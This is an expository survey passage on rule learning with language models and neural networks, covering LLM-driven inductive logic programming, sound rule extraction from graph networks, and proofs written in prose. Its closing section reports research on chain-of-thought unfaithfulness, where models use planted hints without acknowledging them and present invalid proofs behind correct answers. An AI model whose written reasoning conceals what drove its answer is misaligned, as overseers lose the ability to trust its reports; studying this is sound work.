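A language model can suggest a long rule without first working through the shorter ones. *Inductive Learning of Logical Theories with LLMs* (Gandarela de Souza, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) tested this on 105 small artificial datasets, with Popper for comparison. For up to four rounds, the models wrote rules in Prolog and received the rules' scores and the misclassified examples. The relations had names such as p3 and p4, which gave no hint of their meaning.

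Long chains, in which each relation leads to the next, were the main obstacle for the language models. Chains were the simplest type of rule in the study, and Popper solved them consistently, but no model beat it on them across the noise levels. Noise also hurt the models' performance, although the larger ones still competed with Popper overall. On one type of dataset, GPT-4o's F1 score (1 if the rules cover every positive example and no negative one) fell from 0.75 to 0.22 as the noise level rose from 0.1 to 0.3. Some of the rules used relations that did not exist in the data, and one small model, Gemma 7B, never produced valid Prolog. Running more than three rounds brought no significant improvement. The results provide little evidence about recursion, because Gandarela de Souza and colleagues deleted recursive rules before testing.

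The models that Benterki and colleagues used for ALBI in 2026 did far better. ALBI keeps Popper's loop but replaces the generator with a language model. The model receives the background knowledge, the examples and the permitted relations, and returns three candidates, which Prolog tests. If the best candidate covers some of the positive examples and no negative ones, ALBI keeps the candidate's useful rules and prompts the model for more rules to cover the remaining positive examples. Otherwise, ALBI adds to the next prompt whether the candidate was too general or too specific, along with examples the candidate got wrong. ALBI stops after at most 20 rounds.

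A set of rules that ALBI accepts has passed the same exact test as one from Popper, but ALBI doesn't search exhaustively. Popper turns a failure into a constraint on the solver, while ALBI only describes it in a prompt, so the model may propose something similar again. ALBI also keeps no record of which hypotheses remain. If it stops after 20 rounds without a solution, one may still exist, and if it finds one, there may be a smaller one.

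Benterki and colleagues ran ALBI on 30 error-free tasks from Popper's own benchmark suite, including list programs, game rules and robot strategies. All three models solved every task, and so did Popper:

| System | Tasks solved | Mean rounds | Mean rounds, anonymized names | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | 30 of 30 | 6.8 | not applicable | 82 s |
| ALBI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 of 30 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 334 s |
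| ALBI with Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 of 30 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 398 s |
| ALBI with GPT 5.4 Pro | 30 of 30 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1,632 s |

The difference in rounds is smaller than it looks because each round of ALBI tests three candidates. The models' 1.4 to 1.7 rounds therefore come to about four or five candidates, and they may have considered and rejected others before answering. Popper was also 4 to 20 times faster on average, even though one task, 1d_flip, took it 1,186 seconds, almost half of its total time. Without this task, its mean would be about 44 seconds. All three models solved 1d_flip in one or two rounds. Models probably help most on tasks like this one, where the search must go through very many hypotheses.

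A model might also solve a task by guessing the rule from the relation names. Anyone asked to define grandparent using parent(X,Y) can do so without looking at the data. Benterki and colleagues therefore repeated all 30 tasks with relation names such as p0 and p1. The models still solved every task but needed 1.4 to 1.7 times as many rounds. Renaming should not affect Popper, because its search doesn't use the names.

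This is good evidence that the models do not depend on the names, but weaker evidence that they would succeed on unfamiliar problems. The suite is public, and the models may have seen its tasks or their solutions in training. Even with "last" renamed to p0, a model can easily recognize examples that pair a list with its last element. Every system scored 100%, so the tasks are too easy to show which one is better at finding rules.

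ALBI gave the models only the list of permitted relations, without the limits on variables, premises and rules that Popper had, and it did not enforce the list. In one task, the accepted rules used Prolog's built-in inequality test, which was not on the list. ALBI needed 4 rounds for that task, while Popper, which could not use inequality, needed 26. GPT 5.4 Pro often wrote lists in Prolog's own notation instead of using head and tail. Such rules can be shorter and still correct, but a proof checker that accepts only a restricted language, such as plain Datalog, may reject them.

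### A correct rule that the examples did not protect

One of the 30 tasks was to learn Andersen's points-to analysis, which works out what each pointer in a program may refer to. The analysis has four rules, and the hardest concerns storing a value. If a program writes the value of z to wherever x points, and x may point to w, then w may point to anything z may point to. The task included only positive examples.

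Gemini produced the textbook solution in one round. Popper's solution also fit the examples, but it relied on coincidences in the background knowledge and, according to Benterki and colleagues, would fail on larger programs. As with SCAN, no example ruled out an overly general rule, so Popper could only return the smallest hypothesis that covered the positive examples. Gemini probably learned the analysis from its training data. If so, the correct rules came from that data, and the examples were merely consistent with them.

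GPT 5.4 Pro also produced a correct rule, but a wrong one replaced it during simplification. After finding a solution, ALBI prompts the model three times for a simpler version and keeps the simplest one that passes an exact test against the examples. In this case, the simplified rule passed even though it was wrong. If a simplification deletes a premise, for example, the shorter rule still yields everything that the longer one did. It therefore covers the same positive examples, and only a negative example could expose the additional conclusions.

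### Letting the model propose only the form of a rule

*Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's suggestions more sparingly. Its system, ILP-CoT, learns rules about pictures. A language model that can process images describes each picture as a set of facts and drafts some plausible rules. A program then keeps only the form of each draft, so "dogs are blue" becomes "? are ?". An ILP system called Metagol looks for a rule of that form that fits the facts, such as "cats are yellow". The model supplies part of the language bias, which a user would otherwise have to write.

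On a benchmark of pictures with colored shapes, ILP-CoT classified 82% of the test images correctly, compared with 36% when the same small model (Qwen-7B) wrote the final rule itself. The search can find only rules of the forms the model suggested. Metagol tests its rules against facts the model extracted from the pictures, so a rule can pass an exact test and still be wrong because the model misidentified a color. To catch such errors, ILP-CoT queries the model again about individual facts when no rule fits.

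### Repairing formulas instead of rejecting them

Popper's suite is too easy for current models, but harder tests exist. Batzoglou (2026), in *INDUCTION*, gives a system several small worlds of 5 to 12 objects each. The objects may have the properties P and Q and stand in the relations R and S, and some of them carry a label. The task is to find one formula that picks out exactly the labeled objects in every world. An example is:

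$$\forall y\,\big(R(x,y) \rightarrow \exists z\, S(y,z)\big)$$

This picks out each x for which every object that x is related to by R is related to something by S. Plain Datalog rules cannot express "every" in this way. The worlds are small, so a program can evaluate any formula exactly by checking all the objects.

Batzoglou presented the benchmark at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. Its main part has 375 problems in which all the facts are visible. Two other parts, with 200 problems each, hide some facts or add worlds that the formula must not match. To make shortcuts unlikely to work, Batzoglou keeps a pool of about 1,500 rival formulas and adds a new world only if it rules out at least one rival that fit all the previous worlds.

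Grok 4, the best model on the main part of the benchmark, solved 50.7% of the problems with a single prompt. GPT-5.4 solved 43.5%, and the older GPT-4o solved none. A common error was to replace a condition on all related objects with a condition on one of them. Z3, a general-purpose constraint solver, solved 48.8% without a language model when it searched a generic set of formulas for up to 30 minutes per problem. It solved 65.9% with formula patterns designed for that part of the benchmark.

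Many of the models' wrong formulas are nearly right. Batzoglou (2026), in *Hypothesis Frontier*, therefore combines the model with a program that edits its formulas. The program evaluates each formula on every object. If the formula includes objects it shouldn't, the program tries adding a condition that excludes them, and if it misses some, an alternative that covers them. It also tries deleting or changing parts of the formula. The best formula so far and its remaining errors go into the next prompt, for up to six rounds. One run with Grok 4.3 went as follows:

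```
model    some y: S(x,y) and P(y)
             7 objects wrongly included, 10 missed
repair   some y: S(x,y) and (some z: S(y,z) and P(z))
             0 wrongly included, 3 missed
model    some y: S(x,y) and (some z: S(y,z) and (P(z) or Q(z)))
             all correct
```

This run is typical in that the repair removed some errors but not all of them. In the seven model runs where Batzoglou could trace every edit, the best repair reduced a wrong formula's errors in 83% to 98% of cases but removed them all in only 1% to 8%.

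Batzoglou compared Hypothesis Frontier with asking the same model the original question again, for up to the same number of rounds. Hypothesis Frontier solved more problems in all nine comparisons, by 6.2 to 25.0 percentage points, and the confidence interval excluded zero in seven of them. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the repairs and the feedback, because the models in the control runs weren't told which objects they had got wrong.

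The gains are much smaller on worlds that the system has not seen. Batzoglou generated up to five new worlds per problem and checked whether each final formula was still exactly right in all of them. These are the results for six of the comparisons, on 64 especially difficult problems:

| Model | Fits the given worlds: repeated prompting | Fits the given worlds: Hypothesis Frontier | Also right in new worlds: repeated prompting | Also right in new worlds: Hypothesis Frontier |
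|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.1% | 89.1% | 29.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.2% | 81.2% | 28.1% | 32.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 37.5% | 51.6% | 25.0% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 25.0% | 34.4% | 15.6% | 18.8% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 18.8% | 34.4% | 15.6% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 21.9% | 28.1% | 18.8% | 20.3% |

With GPT-5.6 Terra, the method found a fitting formula for 16 more problems, but the number of formulas that also fit the new worlds rose by only 3. With Grok 4.5, that number fell from 16 to 12. Most of the additional formulas fit the given worlds without capturing the concept behind the labels. Many are long lists of special cases. A later section covers the related problem of models that list labels instead of giving a rule.

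A formula's length is a fairly reliable sign of whether it will hold in new worlds. Batzoglou measures length by counting the nodes in the formula's syntax tree, which is roughly the number of symbols. Every final formula that was no longer than the original, the one used to label the worlds, also held in the new worlds. Of those more than 25 nodes longer, at most 1.7% did. However, a user with real data doesn't have the original formula to compare with. And when two formulas for the same problem were both longer than the original, the shorter one did no better in new worlds.

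Hypothesis Frontier also simplifies formulas that fit, and accepts a shorter version only if it gives the same answer for every object in the given worlds. In an extreme case, it cut a formula from 762 nodes to 16, and the short version was right in all five new worlds where the long one was wrong. Most simplifications changed nothing in new worlds, and a few made things worse. ALBI's simplification step uses the same kind of test, but its examples are more likely to catch a bad simplification. Every object without a label serves as a negative example, so a simplified formula that includes too much usually fails.

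On 300 problems from the main part, the solver with the tailored patterns did better in new worlds than any language model tested on them. It solved 59.7% of the problems and found a formula that also held in new worlds for 54.3%. DeepSeek V4 Pro with Hypothesis Frontier solved 67.3% but found such a formula for only 35.7%. On the 64 difficult problems, however, the solver found one for only 25.0%, compared with 32.8% for both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra with Hypothesis Frontier. Batzoglou also combined the two approaches on the set of 300, running the solver first and using the models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, only for the problems it left unsolved. Compared with using Hypothesis Frontier on everything, this raised the share of problems solved from 66.3% to 77.8% and the share with a formula that held in new worlds from 40.5% to 61.8%, with 47% fewer calls to the models. The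 solver's patterns resemble the formulas that Batzoglou used to label the worlds, though, so the benefit should be smaller for a user who knows less about the form of the answer.

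## When a neural network learns the rules, do the extracted rules describe what it computes?

Popper and ALBI test one set of rules at a time. A neural network learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to many numbers to reduce the error. A rule can't be changed by a small amount, because it is either in the program or not. Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, solved this problem by giving the candidate rules adjustable weights. Their system, differentiable ILP, learns the weights from the examples and then prints the rules with high weights.

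The extracted rules look just like Popper's, and a checker can test proofs made with them. But the network that produced them computes with its weights, so its answers may differ from those derived from the rules.

### A weight for every candidate rule

The user supplies a template, and the system writes out every rule that fits it. Each rule has exactly two premises and contains no names, and relations have at most two arguments. Each learned relation gets two rules, so the system keeps a weight for every possible pair of candidates. A function called softmax turns these weights into probabilities that add up to 1. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that grandparent needs only one rule and that there are three candidates, all familiar from the first section:

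```
g1   grandparent(X,Z) :- parent(X,Y), parent(Y,Z)
g2   grandparent(X,Z) :- parent(X,Z)
g3   grandparent(X,Z) :- parent(X,Y), parent(W,Z)
```

Every statement has a value between 0 and 1. Facts start at 1 and all other statements at 0. A rule gives its conclusion the product of its premises' values, or the highest such product if several substitutions lead to the same conclusion. The network then averages over the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. From the facts parent(ann, bob) and parent(bob, carl), one step of inference gives:

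| Statement | Label | g1 | g2 | g3 | Value with probabilities ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | Value with 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grandparent(ann, carl) | true | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| grandparent(ann, bob) | false | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| grandparent(bob, carl) | false | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

The loss is −log v for a positive example with value v, and −log(1 − v) for a negative one. Training reduces this loss by raising the value in the top row, which favors g1 and g3, and lowering the values in the other two rows, which counts against g2 and g3. The weight therefore moves to g1.

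For longer derivations, the network repeats the inference step a fixed number of times. If a statement already has the value x and a new step gives it y, its value becomes x + y − xy. After 6,000 training steps, the system prints every rule with a probability above 0.1, a cutoff that Evans and Grefenstette chose arbitrarily.

The system attempted 20 small tasks, from 200 random starting points each. It learned grandparent in 96.5% of the runs and uncle in 70%, but divisibility by 3 in only 10%. A user can make up for a low success rate by training many times and keeping the run with the lowest loss. In the successful runs on divisibility, the system was trained only on the numbers from 0 to 6, but it invented a relation for "three more than" and produced rules that hold for numbers of any size.

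Gradient descent can also handle wrong labels, which the original Popper could not. When Evans and Grefenstette swapped 10% of the labels, the test error stayed at or near zero on five of six tasks. The main drawback is memory use. The number of weights grows with the number of pairs of rules, so they did not try the larger standard ILP datasets.

### What rounding can change

On data without errors, the probability ended up on a single choice of rules unless training got stuck, so rounding changed almost nothing. If the probability remains spread out, the rules and the network can disagree in both directions. Suppose that one rule has a probability of 0.16 and twelve others have 0.07 each:

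| Statement | Value in the network after one step | Network's answer at a cutoff of 0.5 | Do the printed rules give it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| follows by all twelve weak rules | 12 × 0.07 = 0.84 | yes | no |
| follows only by the 0.16 rule | 0.16 | no | yes |

The system prints only the 0.16 rule. The network accepts the first statement by adding up weak evidence, although no printed rule derives it. It rejects the second statement, even though the printed rule derives it. That rejection depends on the number of inference steps, because the network adds the same conclusion again at each step. After four steps, the value has grown from 0.16 to just over 0.5, and the network accepts the statement.

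A difference between the extracted rules and what the network computes matters when the network continues to give the answers and the rules serve as its explanation. It does not matter when the user discards the network and answers questions with the rules. Gradient descent is then only a search method, and anyone can test the rules on the examples, as with any other hypothesis.

Even correct rules can mislead a reader, as another experiment shows. Evans and Grefenstette connected differentiable ILP to a network that recognizes handwritten digits, and let the system learn which symbol to use for each digit. When the task was to learn "one less than", it assigned the symbol 9 to pictures of 0, the symbol 8 to pictures of 1, and so on. This reversed the numbers, so the system could use the relation it had been given, "one more than", as its rule. The rule describes the computation correctly,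 but a reader has to know what the symbols stand for to understand it.

### Rules from knowledge graphs

Later systems applied the same idea to knowledge graphs, large databases of facts about things and the relations between them, to predict missing facts. Neural Theorem Provers (Rocktäschel and Riedel, 2017) search backward from a goal, but let two different relation names match if their learned vectors are similar. Hierarchical rule induction (Glanois et al., 2022) also compares vectors to fill the slots in a fixed hierarchy of general rule patterns.

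Neural LP, also from 2017, learns chains of relations. It stores each relation as a matrix, and at each step it follows a weighted mixture of all the relations, as *Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining* (2024) explains. The confidence of a chain is the product of the weights along it, which causes a problem. Two correct chains for "uncle" are "father's brother" and "aunt's husband". Suppose the weights are 0.6 for father and 0.4 for aunt in the first step, and 0.6 for brother and 0.4 for husband in the second:

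```
father's brother    0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36
father's husband    0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24
aunt's brother      0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24
aunt's husband      0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16
```

Neural LP can rank two incorrect rules above the second correct one. *DRUM* (2019), by Sadeghian and colleagues, proves that Neural LP's second-ranked rule always shares a relation with its top rule. In their experiment, Neural LP gave high confidence to the rule that a brother is a son, because its best rule for "son" also used "brother". Their system, DRUM, adds up several products of relation weights, so it can give both correct rules a high weight without raising the weights of the incorrect ones.

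Sadeghian and colleagues also had people read the ranked rules from both systems, without knowing which system produced them, and mark the first rule that seemed wrong. DRUM's lists had more correct rules before that point. This is good evidence that DRUM's rules describe families more accurately, but it does not test whether they describe the network. In the example above, the "father's husband" rule is wrong about uncles but describes Neural LP fairly well, because that chain adds 0.24 to the score.

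*RuDaS* (2019), a collection of artificial datasets for testing rule learners, reports that noise has little effect on Neural LP. However, Neural LP scored only about 0.06 to 0.07 with or without noise, while AMIE+, which doesn't use a neural network, scored about 0.2. *Neurosymbolic AI for Reasoning on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (2023) adds that Neural LP and DRUM train only on positive examples, so they too risk learning overly general rules.

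*Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (2022), by Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik, criticized this line of work because researchers often claimed without justification that the extracted rules explained the model, and judged the rules by reading them. That paper and *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (2024), by Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues, formally examined how the rules relate to the model. The rules extracted from these systems can give facts the network does not predict and miss facts it does. In modified versions of Neural LP and DRUM, the rules and the network agree exactly.

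### When a rule is sound for a network

Graph neural networks are the most popular networks for knowledge graphs. They treat each thing as a node and each relation between two things as an edge. Each node has a list of numbers, and each layer uses learned weights to combine a node's numbers with those of its neighbors. The network predicts a fact if the final number reaches a threshold.

Take a one-layer network that labels professors. It gives each person 0.6 points per course taught and 0.5 per student advised, and its threshold is 1. Three rules describe it completely:

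```
professor(X) :- teaches(X,Y), advises(X,Z)               score 1.1
professor(X) :- teaches(X,Y), teaches(X,Z), Y ≠ Z        score 1.2
professor(X) :- advises(X,Y), advises(X,Z), Y ≠ Z        score 1.0
```

Someone who looked only for rules with one premise would find none, even if the network labeled hundreds of professors.

A negative weight could also subtract 0.4 points for each course a person takes. Ann teaches one course and advises one student, so she scores 1.1 and the network labels her a professor. If the database also records that she is taking a language course, her score falls to 0.7 and the network no longer labels her a professor, but the first rule still does.

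A rule r is sound for a network N if the network also predicts everything that the rule gives, whatever the data:

$$T_r(D) \subseteq T_N(D) \quad \text{for every dataset } D$$

Here T_r(D) contains the facts that r derives in one round of application to D, and T_N(D) contains the facts that the network predicts from D. A set of rules is complete for the network if the reverse inclusion holds, so that the rules derive everything the network predicts. Rules that are both sound and complete are equivalent to the network. Soundness is judged against the network's predictions, so a false rule is sound if the network always makes the same mistake.

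### Networks that are equivalent to a set of rules

Without negative weights, the professor network is monotonic, meaning that new facts can add predictions but never remove them. Datalog has the same property. In *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog*, Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023) studied networks that have no negative weights and in which each layer uses either the sum of the neighbors' numbers or the largest of them. They proved that every such network has an equivalent Datalog program, which may also use conditions like Y ≠ Z, and that an algorithm can compute this program from the weights.

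This is surprising because a sum can include any number of neighbors, while a rule mentions only a few. A few are enough in the professor network because two courses already reach the threshold. More courses change nothing, so no rule needs to mention them. If the network used the largest value instead of the sum, even a second course would add nothing, so only the first rule would remain and conditions like Y ≠ Z would be unnecessary.

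The equivalence covers a single round of rule application, so a network of this kind cannot express recursive relations such as "ancestor", which may require any number of steps. The algorithm that computes the program is also more a proof of principle than a practical tool.

In practice, researchers list short candidate rules and test each one. Soundness concerns every possible dataset, but a few tiny datasets are enough to check it for a monotonic network. To test the first professor rule, they give the network only the facts teaches(a, b) and advises(a, c). They repeat the test using the same name for some of a, b and c, since different variables in a rule can stand for the same thing. If the network predicts professor(a) every time, the rule is sound, because adding more facts cannot remove the prediction.

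### Accurate networks with no sound rules

Ordinary networks do have negative weights. In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) show how to prove that a network of a common type, the R-GCN, has no sound rules for a given relation. In the professor network with the negative weight, no rule that concludes "professor" can be sound, because a dataset can satisfy any such rule's premises and also include enough courses taken to push the score below 1. For networks with more layers, Morris and colleagues search for a pattern of added facts that has the same effect.

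They trained R-GCNs on several datasets and added the consequences of known rules to some of them. The simplest of these rules had the form "if R(x, y), then S(x, y)". On a dataset made up mostly of such consequences, the R-GCN was 99.66% accurate, yet every one of its outputs could be pushed down in this way. Every output could also be pushed down in all their other experiments, so no rule was sound for any of these networks.

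This result shows that for each rule there is some dataset on which the network does not follow it, but that dataset may need far more added facts than any real one contains. On ordinary data, the network may follow the rule nearly all the time, but even then a proof that uses the rule guarantees nothing about the network's answer in the next case.

Morris and colleagues also trained the networks with every negative weight set to zero after each training step, which makes them monotonic. On the dataset just mentioned, accuracy was 99.67%, and 98% of the added rules were now sound. When they mixed in rules with exceptions, of the form "if R(x, y) and not S(y, z), then T(x, y)", the restriction lowered accuracy from 89.0% to 66.9% but raised the share of exception-free rules that were sound from 0% to 52%. Accuracy fell because a monotonic network cannot represent an exception, where a new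 fact removes a conclusion. Forcing only about half of the outputs to be monotonic did not help much, since accuracy was still only 69.6% and 30% of the exception-free rules were sound.

### Absurd rules that are sound

Many networks predict edges with a scoring function, which uses the final numbers of two nodes to calculate how likely a relation between them is. Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025), in *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*, extended the equivalence to several types of these functions, again without negative weights.

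The scoring function receives a summary of each person's surroundings, but not whether the two people are connected through the same third person. For a network that takes the largest value among the neighbors, the paper's theorem implies that the grandparent rule can be sound only if a looser rule without the shared Y is also sound. The paper's example of such a looser rule has the form of g3, under which anyone with a child is a grandparent of anyone with a parent.

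Extraction can also show that a network has learned very little. For a network using the NAM scoring function on the NELLv1 benchmark, 970 of the 980 possible one-premise rules were sound. The network found every true fact in the test, but only 52% of the facts it predicted were true, because it classified almost every candidate as true.

*Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) studies networks that average over a node's neighbors. Averaging breaks monotonicity even without negative weights, since a new neighbor with a low value reduces the mean. One such network accepts a node exactly when at least half of its neighbors have some property, a condition that first-order logic cannot express. The paper proves that, within a broad class of monotonic rules, all the sound ones reduce to a very simple form. Such a rule can refer to the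 node's own labels and to whether it has any neighbor of a certain kind, but to nothing else about that neighbor, because one neighbor's properties have a negligible effect on the average once there are enough others.

The effect is clearest on a dataset built from rules of the form "if R(x, y), then R(y, x)". Networks without negative weights reached 100% accuracy on it whether they used sums or means. All the rules behind the dataset were sound for the networks that used sums, but the networks that used means had less than one sound rule each on average.

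The averaging networks were 91.5% accurate on LUBM, an artificial dataset about universities, but rule extraction showed that one of them had learned the rule "everything is a publication". Publications in this dataset have no incoming edges, and the network had apparently learned to treat the absence of evidence as a sign of a publication. On another benchmark, FB237v1, the networks had an average of 29 sound rules with no premises. Testing on held-out data had not revealed any of this.

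The three papers measured the price of removing negative weights on overlapping datasets. Each cell shows accuracy before and after:

| Dataset | Sum | Largest value, with the scoring function RESCAL | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple added rules | 98.9% → 98.8% | 92.7% → 88.6% | 99.5% → 99.8% |
| Simple rules and exceptions | 89.0% → 66.9% | not tested | 86.2% → 71.6% |
| More complex rules and exceptions | 83.3% → 62.7% | 78.0% → 73.2% | not tested |
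| LUBM | not tested | not tested | 97.1% → 91.5% |
| FB237v1 | 68.4% → 75.0% | 58.8% → 91.0% | 68.7% → 71.8% |
| WN18RRv1 | 94.0% → 95.2% | 91.5% → 95.8% | 93.7% → 95.5% |
| NELLv1 | 60.4% → 91.9% | 58.9% → 70.6% | 75.2% → 93.4% |

The losses are large where the data contain exceptions. The gains on the last three datasets, all standard benchmarks, are harder to interpret. On FB237v1 with RESCAL, the unrestricted network was much better at ranking true facts above false ones in the validation data, scoring 0.96 against 0.61, but it accepted far too many false facts in the test. Morris and colleagues suspect overfitting, but the threshold chosen on the validation data may also have fit the test data poorly. A better threshold might remove much of the gain.

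### What a proof certifies about the network

A checker accepts a valid proof from any of these rules. What the proof shows about the network depends on where the rules came from:

| Rules | If there is a proof, does the network give the answer? | If the network gives the answer, is there a proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiable ILP, rounded from spread-out probabilities | not necessarily | not necessarily |
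| Neural LP and DRUM, original versions | not necessarily | not necessarily |
| Neural LP and DRUM, modified versions | yes | yes |
| The R-GCNs trained with negative weights | not necessarily | not necessarily |
| Monotonic sum or maximum networks, short rules tested one by one | yes | not necessarily |
| The same networks, complete equivalent program | yes | yes |
| Averaging networks without negative weights | yes, if the rules are sound | yes, with a rule made for that prediction |

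The last entry refers to a method by Morris and Horrocks that builds a sound rule for any single prediction. The rule describes the node's whole neighborhood and limits the number of neighbors, so that extra neighbors cannot dilute the average. On LUBM, these rules averaged 25 conditions, which is a lot to read, but a rule of the simple form was enough for all but about 22 of 1,990 correct predictions.

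For graph networks, each "yes" applies to one-step proofs. The network is guaranteed to give the conclusion of a two-step proof only if its first output is fed back in for a second run.

A sound rule also doesn't show that the network needed the facts in the proof. For a monotonic network, it shows that those facts are sufficient, so the prediction would stay the same if everything else in the database were deleted. The prediction might also stay the same without those facts, because another rule could lead to it. For example, deleting Ann's only course doesn't change the professor network's prediction if she advises two students. With a complete program, anyone can delete a fact and apply all the rules again to find exactly what the network would predict. A list of short sound rules isn't enough for this check, because the network may also follow a longer rule that nobody tested.

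## What goes wrong when a neural model writes its proof in ordinary language?

Extracting rules from a network's weights is harder than having the network write out its own reasoning. Neural models began writing out their reasoning around 2020, and today's language models do it for almost any question. Their proofs are easy to read but come without a list of permitted rules, so a program can't check the steps against one. A proof may be invalid even when the answer is right, and even a valid proof may have played no part in producing the answer.

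### The first systems

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, introduced RuleTaker, the collection of logic puzzles that Yang and Deng later used to test MetaInduce. A program generates small sets of facts and rules, turns them into English with templates, and computes what follows from them. Clark and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from the English text whether a further statement was true. It was 99% accurate, and still above 95% on puzzles that needed longer chains of reasoning than those in its training data. But it didn't produce proofs for its answers.

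Two later systems added proofs: *PRover* (Saha and colleagues, 2020) and *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2021). On the elephant puzzle from earlier, their proofs would look roughly like this:

```
s1  the elephant is big        s3  big, tall things are strong
s2  the elephant is tall       s4  if something is strong then it likes cats

PRover        s1 → s3    s2 → s3    s3 → s4
ProofWriter   s1, s2 and s3 give "the elephant is strong"
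              this and s4 give "the elephant likes cats"
```

PRover estimates whether each sentence belongs in the proof and whether an arrow connects each pair of sentences. A constraint solver then picks the most probable connected graph. The graph contains only sentences from the puzzle, so the intermediate conclusion that the elephant is strong does not appear in it. A separate part of the network gives the answer, so the answer and the proof can disagree. PRover's proofs were right for 87% of the questions overall, but for only 65% of those that needed five steps.

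ProofWriter generates text in one of two ways. One version writes the answer and the whole proof in a single output. The other writes one conclusion at a time, along with the sentences it came from, adds that conclusion to the text, and repeats until nothing new follows. Critics of prose proofs tend to give this step-by-step version too little credit. It computes later conclusions from a text that includes the earlier ones, so the assembled proof is a record of what the model did, not an explanation added afterward. On RuleTaker, ProofWriter's proofs were 9 percentage points more accurate than those of earlier systems.

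Even so, each single step comes from the network's weights. ProofWriter has no counterpart to the general rule that MetaInduce learns for if-sentences. The two systems' steps can be identical word for word, and equally correct, but only MetaInduce's step is an instance of something that also settles the next case. (A later section compares the two systems' accuracy.)

Tafjord and colleagues scored a proof by comparing it with reference proofs from a logic engine. On RuleTaker this is a strict and reliable test, because the engine has the formal version of every sentence. The test doesn't help a user with a new text, which has no reference proof.

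Gontier and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers*, tested models on problems that needed longer proofs than any in the training data. The models read short stories about families and wrote a proof of how two people were related. They had trouble with the longer problems, although training on longer and more exhaustive proofs helped. Models trained to give only the answer did better on long problems than models that also wrote proofs, so the answer-only models evidently had some way of finding the answer that did not depend on writing the steps down.

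### Right answers with invalid proofs

Suppose someone asks a model for the sum of the first n odd numbers. The model adds up a few cases, gets 1, 4, 9 and 16, and writes that the pattern continues, so the answer is n². The answer is right, but the proof is invalid. The same kind of step would "prove" that n² + n + 41 is always prime, because it is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but it is not prime when n is 40.

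To find out how common this is, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had 13 experienced competition mathematicians grade 5,062 proofs by six language models. One part of the corpus uses 112 competition problems with a definite final answer, and the judges graded only solutions that had reached it. OpenAI's o3 gave a correct proof in 59.5% of its answers. The judges rejected the proofs behind almost 30% of o3's correct final answers, compared with 8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the two models had found a similar share of the final answers.

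The models also rarely reported that they could not solve a problem. They did so in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and 109 of those came from o3.

These models date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones write much better proofs. Some already did that summer. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, had experts mark proofs for 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. o3 earned 20.5% of the points and GPT-5 20.0%, but a version of Gemini Deep Think earned 65.7%. The 59.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a current model's proof is wrong. The gap between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is more informative, because judging by final answers alone would have rated the two about equally.

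*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) provides more recent evidence. Its benchmark, ProofGrid, has models write proofs in a logical notation simple enough to explain in a short prompt, so that a program can find the first real error. Of the 24 models tested, all released from late 2024 onward, the best now do well on several of the basic tasks, but the hardest tasks remain far from solved.

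Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that even top models often write a faulty step that they reject when shown it on its own. For instance, a model might infer P from "if P then Q" and Q in the middle of a long proof, but correctly call the same inference invalid in a separate question. A rule learner applies the same rules in every proof, whereas the standard these models follow seems to vary with context. If so, no fixed list of rules would describe it exactly.

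### Reasoning that did not determine the answer

To test whether a model's written reasoning determined its answer, researchers usually plant a hint. In the version that *CRoS* (2026) describes, researchers start with open-ended questions that the model answers correctly, then add a hint that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to exactly that answer, the hint almost certainly caused the change, because the model is unlikely to hit on the same wrong answer by chance. A second language model then reads the chain of thought (the reasoning written before the answer) and judges whether it acknowledges the hint's influence:

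$$\text{faithfulness score} = \frac{\text{switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all answers switched to the hinted one}}$$

If the hint changes 50 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 10 of those cases, the score is 20%.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) reports tests of this type with six kinds of hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using a hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. The rate was below 20% in many settings, and later papers such as *Mind the GAP* (2026) quote that figure.

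In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), researchers took questions that a model had got wrong, added the right answer as a hint ("I think the answer is …, but I'm not sure"), and kept the cases in which the model then answered correctly without mentioning the hint. They discarded only three cases for reasoning that deferred to the user. Such a model can pass any check of its text, like the network in the first section that guessed the answer about ann and carl and then printed a correct derivation.

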